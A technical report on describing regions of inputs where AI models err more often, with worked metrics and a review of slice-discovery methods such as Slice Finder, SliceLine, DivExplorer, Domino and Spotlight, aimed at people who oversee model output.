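# Describing where an AI model fails so that an overseer can act on it

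## What a description of an error region says and what an overseer can do with it

An error region is a set of possible inputs on which an AI model errs much more often than it does on inputs in general. A description of the region is a rule or sentence that tells people which inputs belong to it. Engineers use such descriptions to repair models. But an overseer, meaning whoever is responsible for how people use the model's output, usually cannot change the model and has to decide what to do with its answers as they arrive.

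*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model that looks for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. The model's AUC was 0.87 over the whole test set. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A radiologist who reviewed the mistakes noticed that many of the missed patients had no chest drain, the tube doctors use to treat a collapsed lung. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The model therefore did worst on untreated patients, whose lives are at risk.

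The developers' usual check could not have shown this, because it reports a model's average performance on held-out data, cases with known answers that they kept out of training. Four fifths of the collapsed lungs in this test set had a drain, so the easy cases dominated the average. The images without a drain form a slice, a subset of a dataset whose members share a property, and nobody had labelled it. In the same paper, a hip-fracture detector found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, which were 38 of the 643.

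### Counting errors inside and outside a region

This report uses an invented example from here on, in which a model classifies road-camera images by whether they show a pedestrian. It makes 800 errors on 10,000 held-out images. A rule is a condition on named attributes that determines whether a case belongs to a region. The proposed rule "night and rain" covers 600 of the images, and the model gets 240 of them wrong and 360 right.

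| Quantity | How to compute it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Base error rate | all errors / all cases | 800 / 10,000 = 8% |
| Region error rate | errors in the region / cases in the region | 240 / 600 = 40% |
| Case share | cases in the region / all cases | 600 / 10,000 = 6% |
| Error coverage | errors in the region / all errors | 240 / 800 = 30% |
| Lift | region error rate / base error rate | 40% / 8% = 5 |

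The 600 images are a slice of the region, which is every rainy night image the cameras might take. The 40% is therefore an estimate of how the model will do across the region.

Lift also equals error coverage divided by case share (30% / 6% = 5), so a reader can calculate one of these numbers when a paper omits it. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) defines error rate, error coverage and base error rate as the table does, and applies them to an image classifier that had trouble with purses. The classifier misclassified 30.9% of purse images overall and 41.8% of those where a feature that seems to track the buckle was weak. This group held 64% of the errors, but its lift is only 1.35, so it must contain about 47% of all purse images. An overseer would have to review nearly half the purse images for a modest gain. An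 engineer can still use the finding by adding purses without buckles to the training data, and Singla and colleagues offer their rules as guidance for engineers, not as predictions of single failures.

Error coverage reported without a case share can be even more misleading. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 current models on 544 questions that people find easy. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and 73% of the wrong answers concerned visual perception. The lift for perception would be about 2.2 if a third of the questions tested it, but only 1 if 73% did, in which case perception would not be an error region.

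Some papers use a different quantity with a confusingly similar name. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, measure groups by "error ratio", the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones. For night and rain that is 240 / 360 = 0.67, which does not mean that the model gets 67% wrong. To turn an error ratio r into an error rate, compute r / (1 + r): 0.67 becomes 40%, and the cutoff of 0.5 in that paper means one answer in three. The ratio has no upper limit, and for a group with no right answers it has no value. Stringham and colleagues left out one school mathematics standard, on which accuracy was 0%, to keep it from skewing the analysis. Nor does dividing two error ratios give the lift. In the running example it gives 7.7. (Anyone checking the paper should know that the sentence defining its two subsets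 swaps their names; the worked figures are wrong over right.)

### Choosing the vocabulary

What a description can express depends on the words available to whoever writes it, and this choice comes before any search for regions.

The easiest descriptions of an error region to apply use information already on file, such as the hour, the camera, the patient's age or the scanner setting, because an overseer can look up whether a new case fits. A hospital evaluation from September 2026, *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography*, gives an example. A commercial tool for spotting blood clots in the lung was 99.6% accurate on 4,344 scans but found only 21 of 32 clots. Clots were so rare that a tool that never flagged one would have been 99.3% accurate. The tool found 7 of 9 clots on scans from the late arterial phase, timed for when the injected dye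 fills the arteries, and 9 of 16 on scans from the later venous phase. A hospital knows the phase of every scan, so it could immediately start sending venous scans to a second reader. Whether it should is less clear, since the difference between 7 of 9 and 9 of 16 could easily be chance.

Recorded attributes can't describe a failure if nobody recorded the relevant attribute. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives the example of image quality, which can degrade a model without leaving a trace in the clinical log. In *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) tested how much recorded attributes help. They trained chest X-ray classifiers to fail on a planted group of images, used software to search for the group, and checked the ten images that the software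 placed most firmly in its best slice. When the failure lay in rare side-view images, 91% of those ten belonged to the planted group if the software used only the recorded metadata, against 62% if it used only the images. This is expected, because the metadata include the view. But when the researchers planted the failure by corrupting labels on frontal views, the figure for metadata alone was 36%, although the view was recorded there too. Liu and colleagues attribute this to unstable clustering on a small test set. Recording the relevant attribute therefore helps a great deal, but the search can still miss the failure.

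When the file lacks the needed tags, people or language models can write them. Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025), in *HiBug2*, distinguish an attribute ("object pose") from its tags ("standing", "lying down"), and use a language model that can read images to tag a whole dataset before anyone looks for errors. Every group then has a readable name, but a person or model has to think of the attribute first. Chen and colleagues found that earlier methods focused on the main object and neglected backgrounds and image-wide properties such as lighting. The number of combinations also grows quickly as attributes are added, and 20 attributes with four tags each already allow 72,960 combinations of three tags from different attributes. Zhang et al. (2025), in *GH-ESD*, object that using tags assumes a failure can be split into independent pieces. For example, the tags "cyclist" and "van" don't record that the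 cyclist is half hidden behind the van.

Clustering reverses the order by grouping the failures first and naming the groups afterwards. Software turns each image or text into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar items lie close together, and groups the failures whose embeddings are close. A person or a language model then names each group. This can reveal a kind of failure that nobody had thought of, but some groups have no good name, and the naming step can then produce a phrase like "a photo of setup by banana", an example that Chen and colleagues relay. Even when a name is sensible, the software and the overseer may pick out different images, because the software assigns a new image by its embedding and the overseer has only the words. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes* adds the more basic objection that training pushes a network to ignore nuisance variation, so the network's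 own embeddings may contain little information about the image quality that caused the failure.

The last option is to take the words of the description from inside the model. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people understand, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and then computes its diagnosis from those predictions. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) build descriptions from these concepts. They argue that a separate language model captioning a cluster has no access to the reasons for the errors and may supply a plausible wrong one. That seems right, but the method needs a concept bottleneck model. It also groups only the cases that the model got wrong, so somebody still has to count the correct answers in a region to calculate its error rate. And since these errors typically start with a mispredicted concept, an overseer should not rely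 on the model's concept predictions to decide which new cases belong to the region.

For oversight, it is probably best to describe a failure by recorded attributes whenever they fit it even roughly, because two people applying the description will agree on which cases match. Tags are the next best option, and clusters and learned concepts can help find missing tags.

### What makes a description usable

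An overseer needs to be able to tell whether a case fits the description before anyone uses the model's answer. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health feature, which advises people how urgently to seek care, on cases written by clinicians. It gave the right advice for 93% of semi-urgent cases and 48% of emergencies. "Do not trust it in an emergency" is accurate but nearly useless to a patient who is asking because they do not know whether this is one. A patient could follow "Do not trust it about an asthma attack". The feature sent 28 of 32 asthma emergencies to a doctor within a day or two instead of to the emergency department, while it never under-triaged textbook emergencies such as stroke in 128 responses. But all 32 asthma cases are variants of one patient, so the evidence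 for the asthma rule is thin.

The way analysts group the data can cause the same problem. Singla and colleagues look for rules both among images that truly show a given object and among images that the model classifies as showing it. When the model is in use, an overseer knows only the model's classification, so they can't tell which images belong to the first group.

Several studies found that AI weather models, though better on average, forecast record-breaking extremes worse than physics-based models. Nobody can be certain that a day belongs to this error region until the record has been broken. The description has also become outdated. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) found that AI models that forecast probabilities outperformed physics-based models on record heat too, in all regions and at all lead times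 they considered. They attribute part of the earlier result to judging extremes by single-valued forecasts.

The overseer must also be able to act when an input matches the description. When an image matches "night and rain", the operator can block the model's answer, have a person look at the image, reroute it to another system such as radar, or let the answer through and keep a separate count of errors. Handing a case to a person or another model instead of using the answer is called deferral. It goes further than abstention, which, as *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) notes, means only not answering in most of the research. If a person checked all 600 images without making a mistake, the system's error rate would fall from 8% to 5.6%, but 360 of the checks would be on answers that were already right.

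The action can be as large as a recall. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports one in June 2026 over cars that drove past ramp-closure signs. Whether any action is needed depends more on the user than on the model. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* describes an image classifier that seemed to struggle with car interiors and racing cars. The errors on racing cars would matter to a Formula 1 broadcaster, but a robotaxi company could ignore the ones on interiors. A description can also be too broad to act on. Stringham and colleagues give the example of "complex problem solving", in contrast to "linear equations in one variable", which an overseer can turn directly into an instruction not to use the model for those equations.

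### Regions and confidence scores

Many systems already attach a confidence score to each answer, an estimate of how likely it is to be right, which raises the question of why an overseer also needs descriptions. An overseer can find many errors with a good score alone. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports that when language models were tested on reasoning and agent tasks, the most confident tenth of answers were 98% right and the least confident tenth 28% right. The least confident fifth contained half of all errors, which is a lift of 2.5, with more coverage than the night and rain example.

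Technically, "score below 0.6" also defines an error region, but the cases in it may have nothing else in common. The score ranks individual cases, usually after the model has run, and doesn't show what kind of case the model gets wrong. A hospital can't use it to plan staffing or to tell a new doctor what to look out for.

A confidence score can also fail for a whole category of cases. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, asked small open models yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "no" to all 864 questions about collapsed lungs, though the correct answer to half of them was "yes". Its average confidence on these questions was 97.6% and its accuracy was 50%. It rejected this diagnosis more firmly than any of the other six. The model's overall accuracy was only 52%, so a good average was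 not hiding this failure. A confidence threshold would have accepted most of these answers. A clerk could stop all of them by applying the rule "questions about a collapsed lung".

Better calibration would not be enough to fix this. A score is calibrated if, among cases given a 20% risk, about one in five has the event. Developers usually check this overall or for a few preset groups, which can miss errors in other groups. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) reports an example in synthetic patient data with no detectable overall error, where the predicted risk was still too low for a third of the patient-years and too high elsewhere. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) cites a 2021 result that abstaining on low scores can widen the gaps between groups. An overseer can still use scores together with a description of the error region. For example, an overseer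 with time to check only 300 of the 600 rainy night images might take the 300 with the lowest scores.

### Fidelity, stability and coverage

Anyone can write a plausible sentence about where a model fails, so a description has to pass some tests before an overseer relies on it.

- **Fidelity** is how well the cases that match the words coincide with cases on which the model really does worse.
- **Stability** is how far the same regions and descriptions come out again on new data, with another random start or from another reader.
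- **Coverage** is the share of all the model's errors that fall inside the described regions; night and rain leaves 560 of the 800 outside. An empty list of regions is no comfort here, since, as *KAISEN* (2026) points out about audits of clinical models, a clean result can also mean that the auditor examined the wrong features or had too few cases to detect anything.

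## Finding rules when the cases have named attributes

When every held-out case has named attributes and a mark for whether the model got it right, software can look for rules such as "night and rain" by counting the errors among the cases that match each rule. The difficulty is again the number of combinations. A rule can fix each attribute to one value or ignore it, so 20 attributes with four values each give about 95 trillion (5^20 − 1) possible rules. Most of them match no case in the dataset, and many others match too few to give a reliable error rate.

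The error rate of a short rule is also a poor guide to which longer rules are worth trying, since an extra condition can raise the rate or lower it. Suppose the road-camera images include these groups:

| Rule | Images | Errors | Region error rate | Error coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| night | 2,500 | 380 | 15.2% | 47.5% |
| rain | 1,500 | 320 | 21.3% | 40% |
| night and rain | 600 | 240 | 40% | 30% |
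| night, rain and wet lens | 120 | 72 | 60% | 9% |
| fog | 400 | 40 | 10% | 5% |

The groups overlap, so one error can count towards several rows. Almost all of the excess errors are in rainy night images, which make night and rain each look like a problem on their own. The model gets only 7.4% of dry night images and 8.9% of rainy daytime images wrong. Some search procedures never test the combination of night and rain.

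### Decision trees

The simplest procedure is to train a decision tree to predict the model's errors. The software tries every condition, divides the cases in two using the one that best separates errors from correct answers, and repeats this within each part. The path to each final group, or leaf, is a rule. With the conditions in the table, the tree would divide the images by rain and then divide the rainy ones by night, which isolates the images taken at night in rain.

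Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz used trees this way in Pandora (2018), which took its attributes from crowd workers and from the intermediate outputs of the AI system under study. Singla and colleagues' method, Barlow, takes them from a second neural network instead. It fits a separate tree for each object class, because the model can fail in very different ways on different classes. It keeps the 20 features that carry the most information about the errors and limits each tree to three levels, since people can only hold a few conditions in mind. A path becomes a rule only if its leaf contains enough of the errors and has an error rate far enough above the base error rate.

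The usual accuracy measures don't help in judging such a tree, because a leaf with a 40% error rate still predicts "correct". By those measures, a tree that isolates night and rain catches no errors. Singla and colleagues instead average the error rates of the leaves, weighting each by its error coverage. For a tree that separates night and rain from everything else, this gives 30% × 40% + 70% × 6.0% = 16.2%, about twice the base error rate. For their purse images, the average is 34.3%, not much above the base of 30.9%. The purse figures come from the classifier's own training images, which the researchers chose because there were about 1,300 per class instead of 50. Error rates on new images could well be higher.

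A tree puts each case into exactly one leaf, which is a problem when regions overlap. Suppose the model also fails often at night with one camera. Once the tree has divided the images by rain, that region is split in two, and both parts may be too small to stand out. The tree also selects each condition for its immediate benefit, so it can miss a combination of conditions that raises the failure rate only when they occur together.

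### Slice Finder

Testing each rule separately avoids the first of these problems. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, introduced Slice Finder, which searches a lattice, a network that links each rule to the longer rules made by adding one condition. The software tests all rules with one condition, then rules with two, and so on, and a case may match any number of them. For each rule it computes an effect size:

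effect size = √2 × (mean loss inside − mean loss outside) / √(variance inside + variance outside)

Loss measures how wrong an answer is. If an error counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0, the effect size is 0.32 for night, 0.47 for rain and 0.88 for night and rain combined. Slice Finder takes the rules whose effect size is above a chosen threshold and tests whether their excess loss is statistically significant, correcting for the number of tests. It adds further conditions only to rules that did not pass, and stops once it has found as many rules as the user asked for.

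This keeps the output short but can hide the worst region. With a threshold of 0.4, which Chung and colleagues used in several experiments, "rain" passes, and the software never tests "night and rain" because that region lies inside one already on the list. An overseer would then have 1,500 images to check instead of 600, and the error rate in the extra 900 would be barely above average. A threshold of 0.5 would fix this, but nobody could know that before seeing the result.

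Chung and colleagues compared the lattice search with a tree on a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000, using 30,000 census records. The top five rules from the lattice had one condition each. The largest, "married", covered 14,065 people with an effect size of 0.58. The next two, "husband" and "wife", covered mostly the same people as "married", so overlap can also fill a short list with near-duplicates. The tree started with the same "married" rule, but its other four rules had at least four conditions each, and two of them covered only seven and five people. On 984 credit card transactions, half of them fraudulent, the tree could find no more than seven problem groups before its leaves became too small to divide.

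### SliceLine

Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, objected that Slice Finder's stopping rule might hide the most interesting regions. Their method gives every rule a score and finds the rules with the highest scores, however many conditions they have. Written with lift and case share, the score is:

score = w × (lift − 1) − (1 − w) × (1 / case share − 1)

The first part rewards a high error rate, the second penalises a small region, and the weight w sets the balance. In the paper's notation, w is α, lift is the average error in the slice divided by the average error overall, and 1 / case share is n/|S|. Most of the experiments use a weight of 0.95. With that weight, night and rain scores 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 15.67 = 3.80 − 0.78 = 3.02. The wet-lens rule scores 2.06, rain 1.30 and night 0.7, so night and rain ranks first.

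The ranking of the rules depends heavily on the weight. At 0.99, the wet-lens rule scores higher, 5.6 to 3.8. At 0.5, which the paper calls balanced and gives as the default in its algorithm, SliceLine would return nothing. It only returns rules with positive scores, and at that weight the score equals (error coverage − 1) / (2 × case share), which can't be above zero. The night-and-rain rule is returned only at weights of about 0.8 or more.

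SliceLine also goes through the rules level by level, but it can skip most of them without losing any of the top ones. This works because adding a condition can only remove cases, so a longer rule can't match more cases or contain more errors than any shorter rule it extends. SliceLine uses these two limits to compute the highest score the longer rule could reach.

Fog, for example, covers 400 images and 40 errors. By default, SliceLine requires a rule to cover at least 100 cases in a dataset of 10,000. Even if another condition narrowed the rule to 100 foggy images that included all 40 errors, the score would be 3.80 − 4.95 = −1.15, and no size between 100 and 400 brings it above zero. The software can therefore discard every rule that includes fog without counting any more images. It also discards a rule if its best possible score is no higher than the lowest score on the current list of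 top rules, or if one of the shorter rules it contains has already been discarded.

The result is exact, meaning that the list is the same as if the software had tested everything, but only for this score. Those 100 foggy images would have a 40% error rate, the same as night and rain, but SliceLine would leave them out because there are too few.

The guarantee also covers only rules up to the maximum length the user sets. On a census dataset of 32,561 people with 14 attributes, the search needed no such limit and never took longer than 68 seconds. On three other datasets, two of them with strongly correlated columns, Sagadeeva and Boehm had to limit rules to three or four conditions. On 192 million rows of advertising data, only 209 of about 76 million single conditions matched enough rows to meet the minimum size, and a search for rules with up to six conditions took less than 45 minutes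 on a cluster of computers.

SliceLine is still in use. Apache's machine learning system, SystemDS, includes it, and de Daran (2025) documents a Python version in *Sliceline*. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) applies it to image models, with rules that combine attributes such as a person's gender and how much of the person is hidden.

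### DivExplorer

DivExplorer, from 2021, returns every rule that matches enough cases, instead of using a score to choose among them. *Looking for Trouble*, by Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis, builds it on frequent-pattern mining, a family of algorithms for finding values that often occur together. These algorithms narrow the search using the fact that every part of a frequent combination must itself be frequent, which *AutoSlicer* (2022) calls the downward closure lemma. If the minimum is 100 images and only 80 show snow, the algorithm ignores every combination that includes snow. DivExplorer counts errors while it counts cases, so computing the error rates takes almost no extra time. It then reports each rule's divergence, which is the error rate inside the group minus the overall error rate. For night and rain, the divergence is 32 percentage points.

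Pastor and colleagues tested the value of a complete search on 50,000 artificial cases with ten two-valued attributes. They planted errors wherever the first three attributes were equal, that is, all zeros or all ones. DivExplorer ranked these two combinations highest. Slice Finder, at its default threshold, stopped after reporting the six pairs of attribute values contained in them. It found the full combinations only after the researchers raised the threshold to 1.65, and it took 18 seconds, compared with 4 for DivExplorer. Wu later reproduced the DivExplorer results with the original researchers' help (*Reproducibility Report for ACM SIGMOD 2021 Paper*).

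A complete search produces a very long list. On 45,222 census records with a minimum size of 5%, DivExplorer found 4,534 rules. It can shorten the list by removing any rule that diverges hardly more than a shorter version of itself. With a cutoff of five percentage points, 40 rules remained. The top rule before this step had four conditions (married, professional, white, no capital gains) and a false positive rate 46.9 points above average. The top rule afterwards was "married and professional", which was 43.4 points above average and covered 7% of the records instead of 5%. The shorter rule seems much better for anyone who has to remember it, despite the 3.5-point drop.

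DivExplorer helps users decide which conditions matter by using Shapley values, a method from game theory, to split the divergence among the conditions. Each condition's share is the average amount it adds across all the orders in which the conditions could be added. For night and rain, rain accounts for 19 of the 32 points and night for 13.

*How Divergent Is Your Data?* (Pastor, Gavgavian and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates the tool on COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders marked as high risk, was 8.8% overall but 30.8% for African-American men aged 25 to 45 with more than three prior offences. Removing near-duplicates cut the list of rules from 313 to 51. The tool also identifies subgroups in which a problem nearly disappears. Men with more than three prior offences had a false negative rate 13 points above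 average, but the gap was 0.3 points for those over 45, so a warning about this group should be limited to men aged 45 or under.

The false discovery rate, the share of "high risk" answers that are wrong, is more useful than the false positive rate to an overseer deciding whether to trust such an answer. DivExplorer can search on either rate.

### Where to cut a numeric attribute

Slice Finder's lattice search, SliceLine and the original DivExplorer all need numeric attributes, such as age or speed, to be cut into ranges before the search starts. Badly chosen ranges can hide a group with a high error rate. On COMPAS, the false positive rate was 21.9% for defendants with more than three prior offences and 38.4% for those with more than eight, so a single range for everyone above three would hide the higher rate. Narrow ranges only partly solve this, because combining several of them soon leaves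 too few cases.

*A Hierarchical Approach to Anomalous Subgroup Discovery* (Pastor, Baralis and de Alfaro, 2023) extended DivExplorer to use the errors when choosing where to split numeric attributes into ranges, and to mix wide and narrow ranges in one rule. When each rule had to cover at least 5% of the cases, the most divergent COMPAS rule was 22.0 points above average with hand-chosen ranges, 36.3 with fitted ranges and 37.8 when the search could also mix widths, so most of the gain came from better splits.

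Mixing range widths mattered far more in an artificial test where errors clustered around one point in three dimensions. The best rule with fixed ranges had an error rate only 4.5 points above average, compared with 22.9 points for the best rule with mixed ranges. SliceLine, given the same fixed ranges, found the same weak rule as the original DivExplorer. Slice Finder stopped at a rule with a single condition, and with a higher threshold it returned a group of 13 cases out of 10,000. This direct comparison of the three older methods is useful, although it comes from the developers of one of them.

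### Learning rules on the errors that remain

Another approach collects precise rules a few at a time, without trying to cover every error. Gao, Singh and Mooney (2022), in *Towards Automated Error Analysis*, did this for two question-answering models with a rule-learning library called SkopeRules. They described each question by its words and by broader categories, so that "lemon" also counted as "edible fruit". For questions about images, they added detected objects and a caption. The software selected the 100 features most closely associated with errors and looked for rules for which at least 60% of the matching cases were errors. It then removed the cases these rules covered and repeated the process, for up to 50 rounds. The researchers dropped any rule that fell below 60% on a held-out tenth of the data.

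For ViLBERT, which answers questions about images, this produced 404 rules that covered 14.1% of the errors. Some were clear and useful. For example, the model got 82.7% of "what" questions about letters wrong, and 90.7% of "what time" questions when there was a clock in the image. Gao and colleagues used 40 of the rules to send questions about written text to a specialised model, which raised overall accuracy from 69.64% to 69.82%.

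For RoBERTa, which answers common-sense questions, 81 rules covered 60.8% of the errors. However, the percentages reported for individual rules fit a total of only 283 errors. If that total is right, the 81 rules cover 172 errors, or about two each, so they do little to condense the list of errors. One rule with a 100% error rate would rest on only three cases.

Other rules in the study would mislead an overseer for different reasons. "The answer contains an American state" had an error rate of 70%, but it refers to the correct answer, which the overseer doesn't have. Some rules about "where" questions described a fault in the marking, such as the answer "field" being marked wrong because the answer key had "soccer field". It is worth reading some of the matching cases before acting on any rule.

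The 60% cutoff also excludes useful regions when errors are rare. Night and rain would fail it despite its lift of 5.

### Rules attached to the model's answer

An overseer who sees the model's answer can include it in the rule. *Rule-Based Error Detection and Correction to Operationalize Movement Trajectory Classification* (Xi, Scaria and colleagues, 2023) does this for models that classify GPS tracks as walking, cycling, driving, or travelling by bus or train. For each class, the software learns a rule of the form "if the model gives this answer and any of these conditions holds, treat the answer as an error". The rule joins its conditions with "or", whereas the methods above use "and".

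The software starts with an empty list and keeps adding the condition that catches the most errors. It may only add conditions that keep the loss of recall within a set limit, where recall is the share of a class's true members that the model finds. Xi and colleagues prove that the loss is exactly:

loss of recall = (1 − c) × s × R / P

Here s is the share of the model's answers for the class that the rule rejects, c is the share of those rejections that are right, R is the model's original recall, and P is its original precision (the share of its answers for the class that are right).

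Suppose 2,200 images show a pedestrian. The road-camera model answers "pedestrian" for 2,000 images and is right about 1,700 of them, so precision P is 85% and recall R is 77.3%. If 150 of the 2,000 answers come from rainy nights and 90 of those 150 are wrong, s is 7.5% and c is 60%. Rejecting all 150 raises precision to 88.6% but lowers recall by 2.7 points, because it throws out 60 pedestrians the model had found. For a safety system that could easily be a bad trade, unless a person looks at the rejected images.

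The rules detected errors with an F1 score of 0.875 on the best existing GPS model and 0.984 on another model. F1 combines the share of flagged answers that are wrong with the share of wrong answers that get flagged, and 1 is perfect. A second set of rules replaces some rejected answers with another class. The rules are easy to apply, but they work only after the model has run and can use only conditions that somebody has supplied.

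### Choosing a procedure and a rule

| Procedure | Can regions overlap? | Rule length | Guarantee | Speed | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | No | Grows with each level | None | Fast if shallow | Regions that earlier splits have broken up |
| Slice Finder | Yes | Shortest that pass the tests | No shorter version of a listed rule passes | 18 s on the artificial data | Worse regions inside a listed one |
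| SliceLine | Yes | Up to a set limit | Highest scores up to that limit | 5.6 s on census data, up to three conditions | Small regions |
| DivExplorer | Yes | Any | Every rule above the minimum size | 4 s on the artificial data | Regions below the minimum size |
| Repeated SkopeRules | Yes | Short in the published examples | None | Large datasets need dividing first | Regions with moderate error rates |
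| Rules per predicted class | Yes | A list of alternatives | Limited loss of recall on the data used for learning | Fast, since it never revisits a choice | Errors outside the supplied conditions |

The times come from different computers and datasets, so they only show that a thorough search of an ordinary table takes seconds. Speed is therefore no longer a good reason to accept a search that stops early, unless the data has many correlated attributes.

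Separate rules are also easier to read than a tree. *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures* (Jodat, Chandar and colleagues, 2023) compared the two on simulated systems, including an aircraft autopilot and a network traffic controller. The trees gave 40% more rules and 10% more conditions, partly because a tree sometimes has to repeat the same series of conditions in several branches. The tree settings came from an earlier method, so other settings might narrow the gap. The systems tested were also conventional control systems, not AI models.

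The study also found that none of the procedures above can express a rule about a sum of attributes unless somebody adds the sum as an attribute. One of its seven rules for the network controller capped the sum of three kinds of traffic, and an engineer with 25 years of experience said he could not have come up with it from his own tests. More data also helped. Jodat and colleagues confirmed 47 autopilot rules from the aircraft's handbook, and the software had to generate tests beyond the initial set to learn any of them.

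Newer tools let users make more of the choices. *Divisi* (2025) uses a fast approximate search and lets analysts re-rank rules, edit them and see on a map how the groups overlap. In a study with 13 practitioners, it helped uncover surprising patterns. Chen and colleagues still search for combinations of tags, but they build longer combinations from shorter ones and drop those with too few images.

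For an overseer, the best default is probably a complete search followed by the removal of near-duplicates, with a shallow tree for a quick first look. Someone still has to choose between short rules that cover many cases and longer rules with higher error rates. One practical way is to start from the narrowest rule and compare the extra errors each wider rule finds with the extra checks it requires. For the road cameras, widening the wet-lens rule to all rainy night images adds 480 checks and finds 168 more errors, a rate of 35%. Widening it again to all rainy images adds 900 checks and finds 80 more errors, a rate of 8.9%. Random checks would find errors at nearly the same rate, 8%, so the rule should stop at rainy night images.

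## Grouping images and text when no attributes are given

The searches in the previous section need a table of attributes. If nobody recorded the hour or the weather for the 10,000 road-camera images, the software has no "night" or "rain" attributes to combine. It has only the images, the correct answers and the model's answers.

Looking through a model's worst mistakes doesn't help much in finding the kinds of input it gets wrong. *The Spotlight* (d'Eon et al., 2021) studied a model that labels Amazon reviews as positive or negative. Almost all the reviews with the highest loss were mislabelled in the dataset, such as an angry complaint with a four-star rating, so they mainly revealed faults in the data.

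Most methods first cluster the cases by their embeddings, then name the clusters where the model makes many errors. Researchers call a cluster coherent if its members share something, but they disagree about how to measure coherence.

### Domino

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022), which most later papers use as a baseline, produces both the groups and their names. It starts from CLIP, a pair of neural networks trained on 400 million captioned images to give a picture and its matching text similar embeddings. CLIP is poorly suited to X-rays and brain recordings, so the researchers trained their own versions for those on doctors' reports.

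The grouping step uses a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of groups and estimates the properties of each. A Domino group has a centre and spread in the embedding space, a mix of correct answers and a mix of model answers. The software scores how well an image fits a group:

fit = group size × closeness to the centre × (share of the group with the same correct answer × share with the same model answer)^γ

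It assigns images to groups by this score, re-estimates the groups, and repeats. With γ at 0, this is ordinary clustering by appearance. Eyuboglu and colleagues set γ to 10, so the answers count heavily. If only half of a group shares an image's correct answer, the image fits 1,024 (2^10) times worse than if the whole group did. Each group therefore tends to contain one kind of outcome, such as missed pedestrians. The starting groups also encourage this, because each has almost entirely one combination of correct answer and model answer.

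In the paper's experiments, Domino fits 25 groups and returns those in which the mix of model answers differs most from the mix of correct answers. A group with as many false alarms as missed pedestrians would score zero even if its error rate were high, so the method relies on γ to separate the two kinds of error into different groups.

To name a group, Domino averages the embeddings of its images and subtracts the average for the group's most common class. The remainder should represent how these images differ from others of their class. Domino then compares it with the embeddings of thousands of candidate phrases and returns the closest. For everyday photographs, the candidates were "a photo of" followed by each of the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia. Because each candidate uses only one of these words, Domino could not return "night and rain" unless someone added phrases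 that combine two.

In *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues apply the method to a car detector that made 155 errors on 50,000 images. One group contained 15 images, mostly of cars the detector had missed, and the closest phrases suggested photos taken from inside a car. Other groups showed off-road cars, vintage trucks, racing cars and police vehicles, but one had no visible theme. They fitted 60 groups and set the weight to 40 instead of 10. They advise lowering the weight when groups seem incoherent and raising it when the model does well on the groups, so the result depends partly on when the user is satisfied.

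Domino needs the model's answers but not access to its internals, so it suits an overseer who has bought the model from someone else. But it also uses the correct answer to place an image in a group. The overseer doesn't have that answer for a new image and can use only the phrase describing the group.

### Searching the model's own representation

Spotlight, d'Eon and colleagues' method, doesn't sort all the cases into groups. It searches for one area with a high average loss in the model's last hidden layer, the list of numbers from which the model computes its answer. Each case gets a weight that is 1 at the centre of the area and falls to 0 at its edge:

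weight = max(1 − τ × distance², 0)

The software adjusts the centre and, through τ, the width to maximise the weighted average loss. The total weight must stay above a minimum, or the area would shrink to the single worst case. To find another area, the software reduces the loss of the cases it has already covered and searches again.

The user sets the minimum size of an area. d'Eon and colleagues tried values from 0.1% to 10% of the dataset. The smallest areas showed no pattern and the largest included too much, so they chose 2% for images and 5% for other data. For the road cameras, 2% means a total weight of 200, so the software could select only the worst part of the 600 rainy night images and report an error rate that is too high for the rest.

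Spotlight returns examples, and a person has to spot the pattern. For a model that guesses gender from faces, the areas it found contained faces in profile, young children and faces in shadow. For Amazon reviews, reading the examples was not enough to spot the pattern, so the researchers listed the words that were unusually common in each area. One list included "que", "como" and "las". These reviews were in Spanish, and the model, which was trained on English, consistently labelled them negative. "Reviews in Spanish" is a useful description for an overseer because anyone can check whether a review fits it before the model runs. On chest X-rays, the researchers noticed images with very high contrast and images with a letter "R" at the side, but they lacked the radiology expertise to interpret the other areas.

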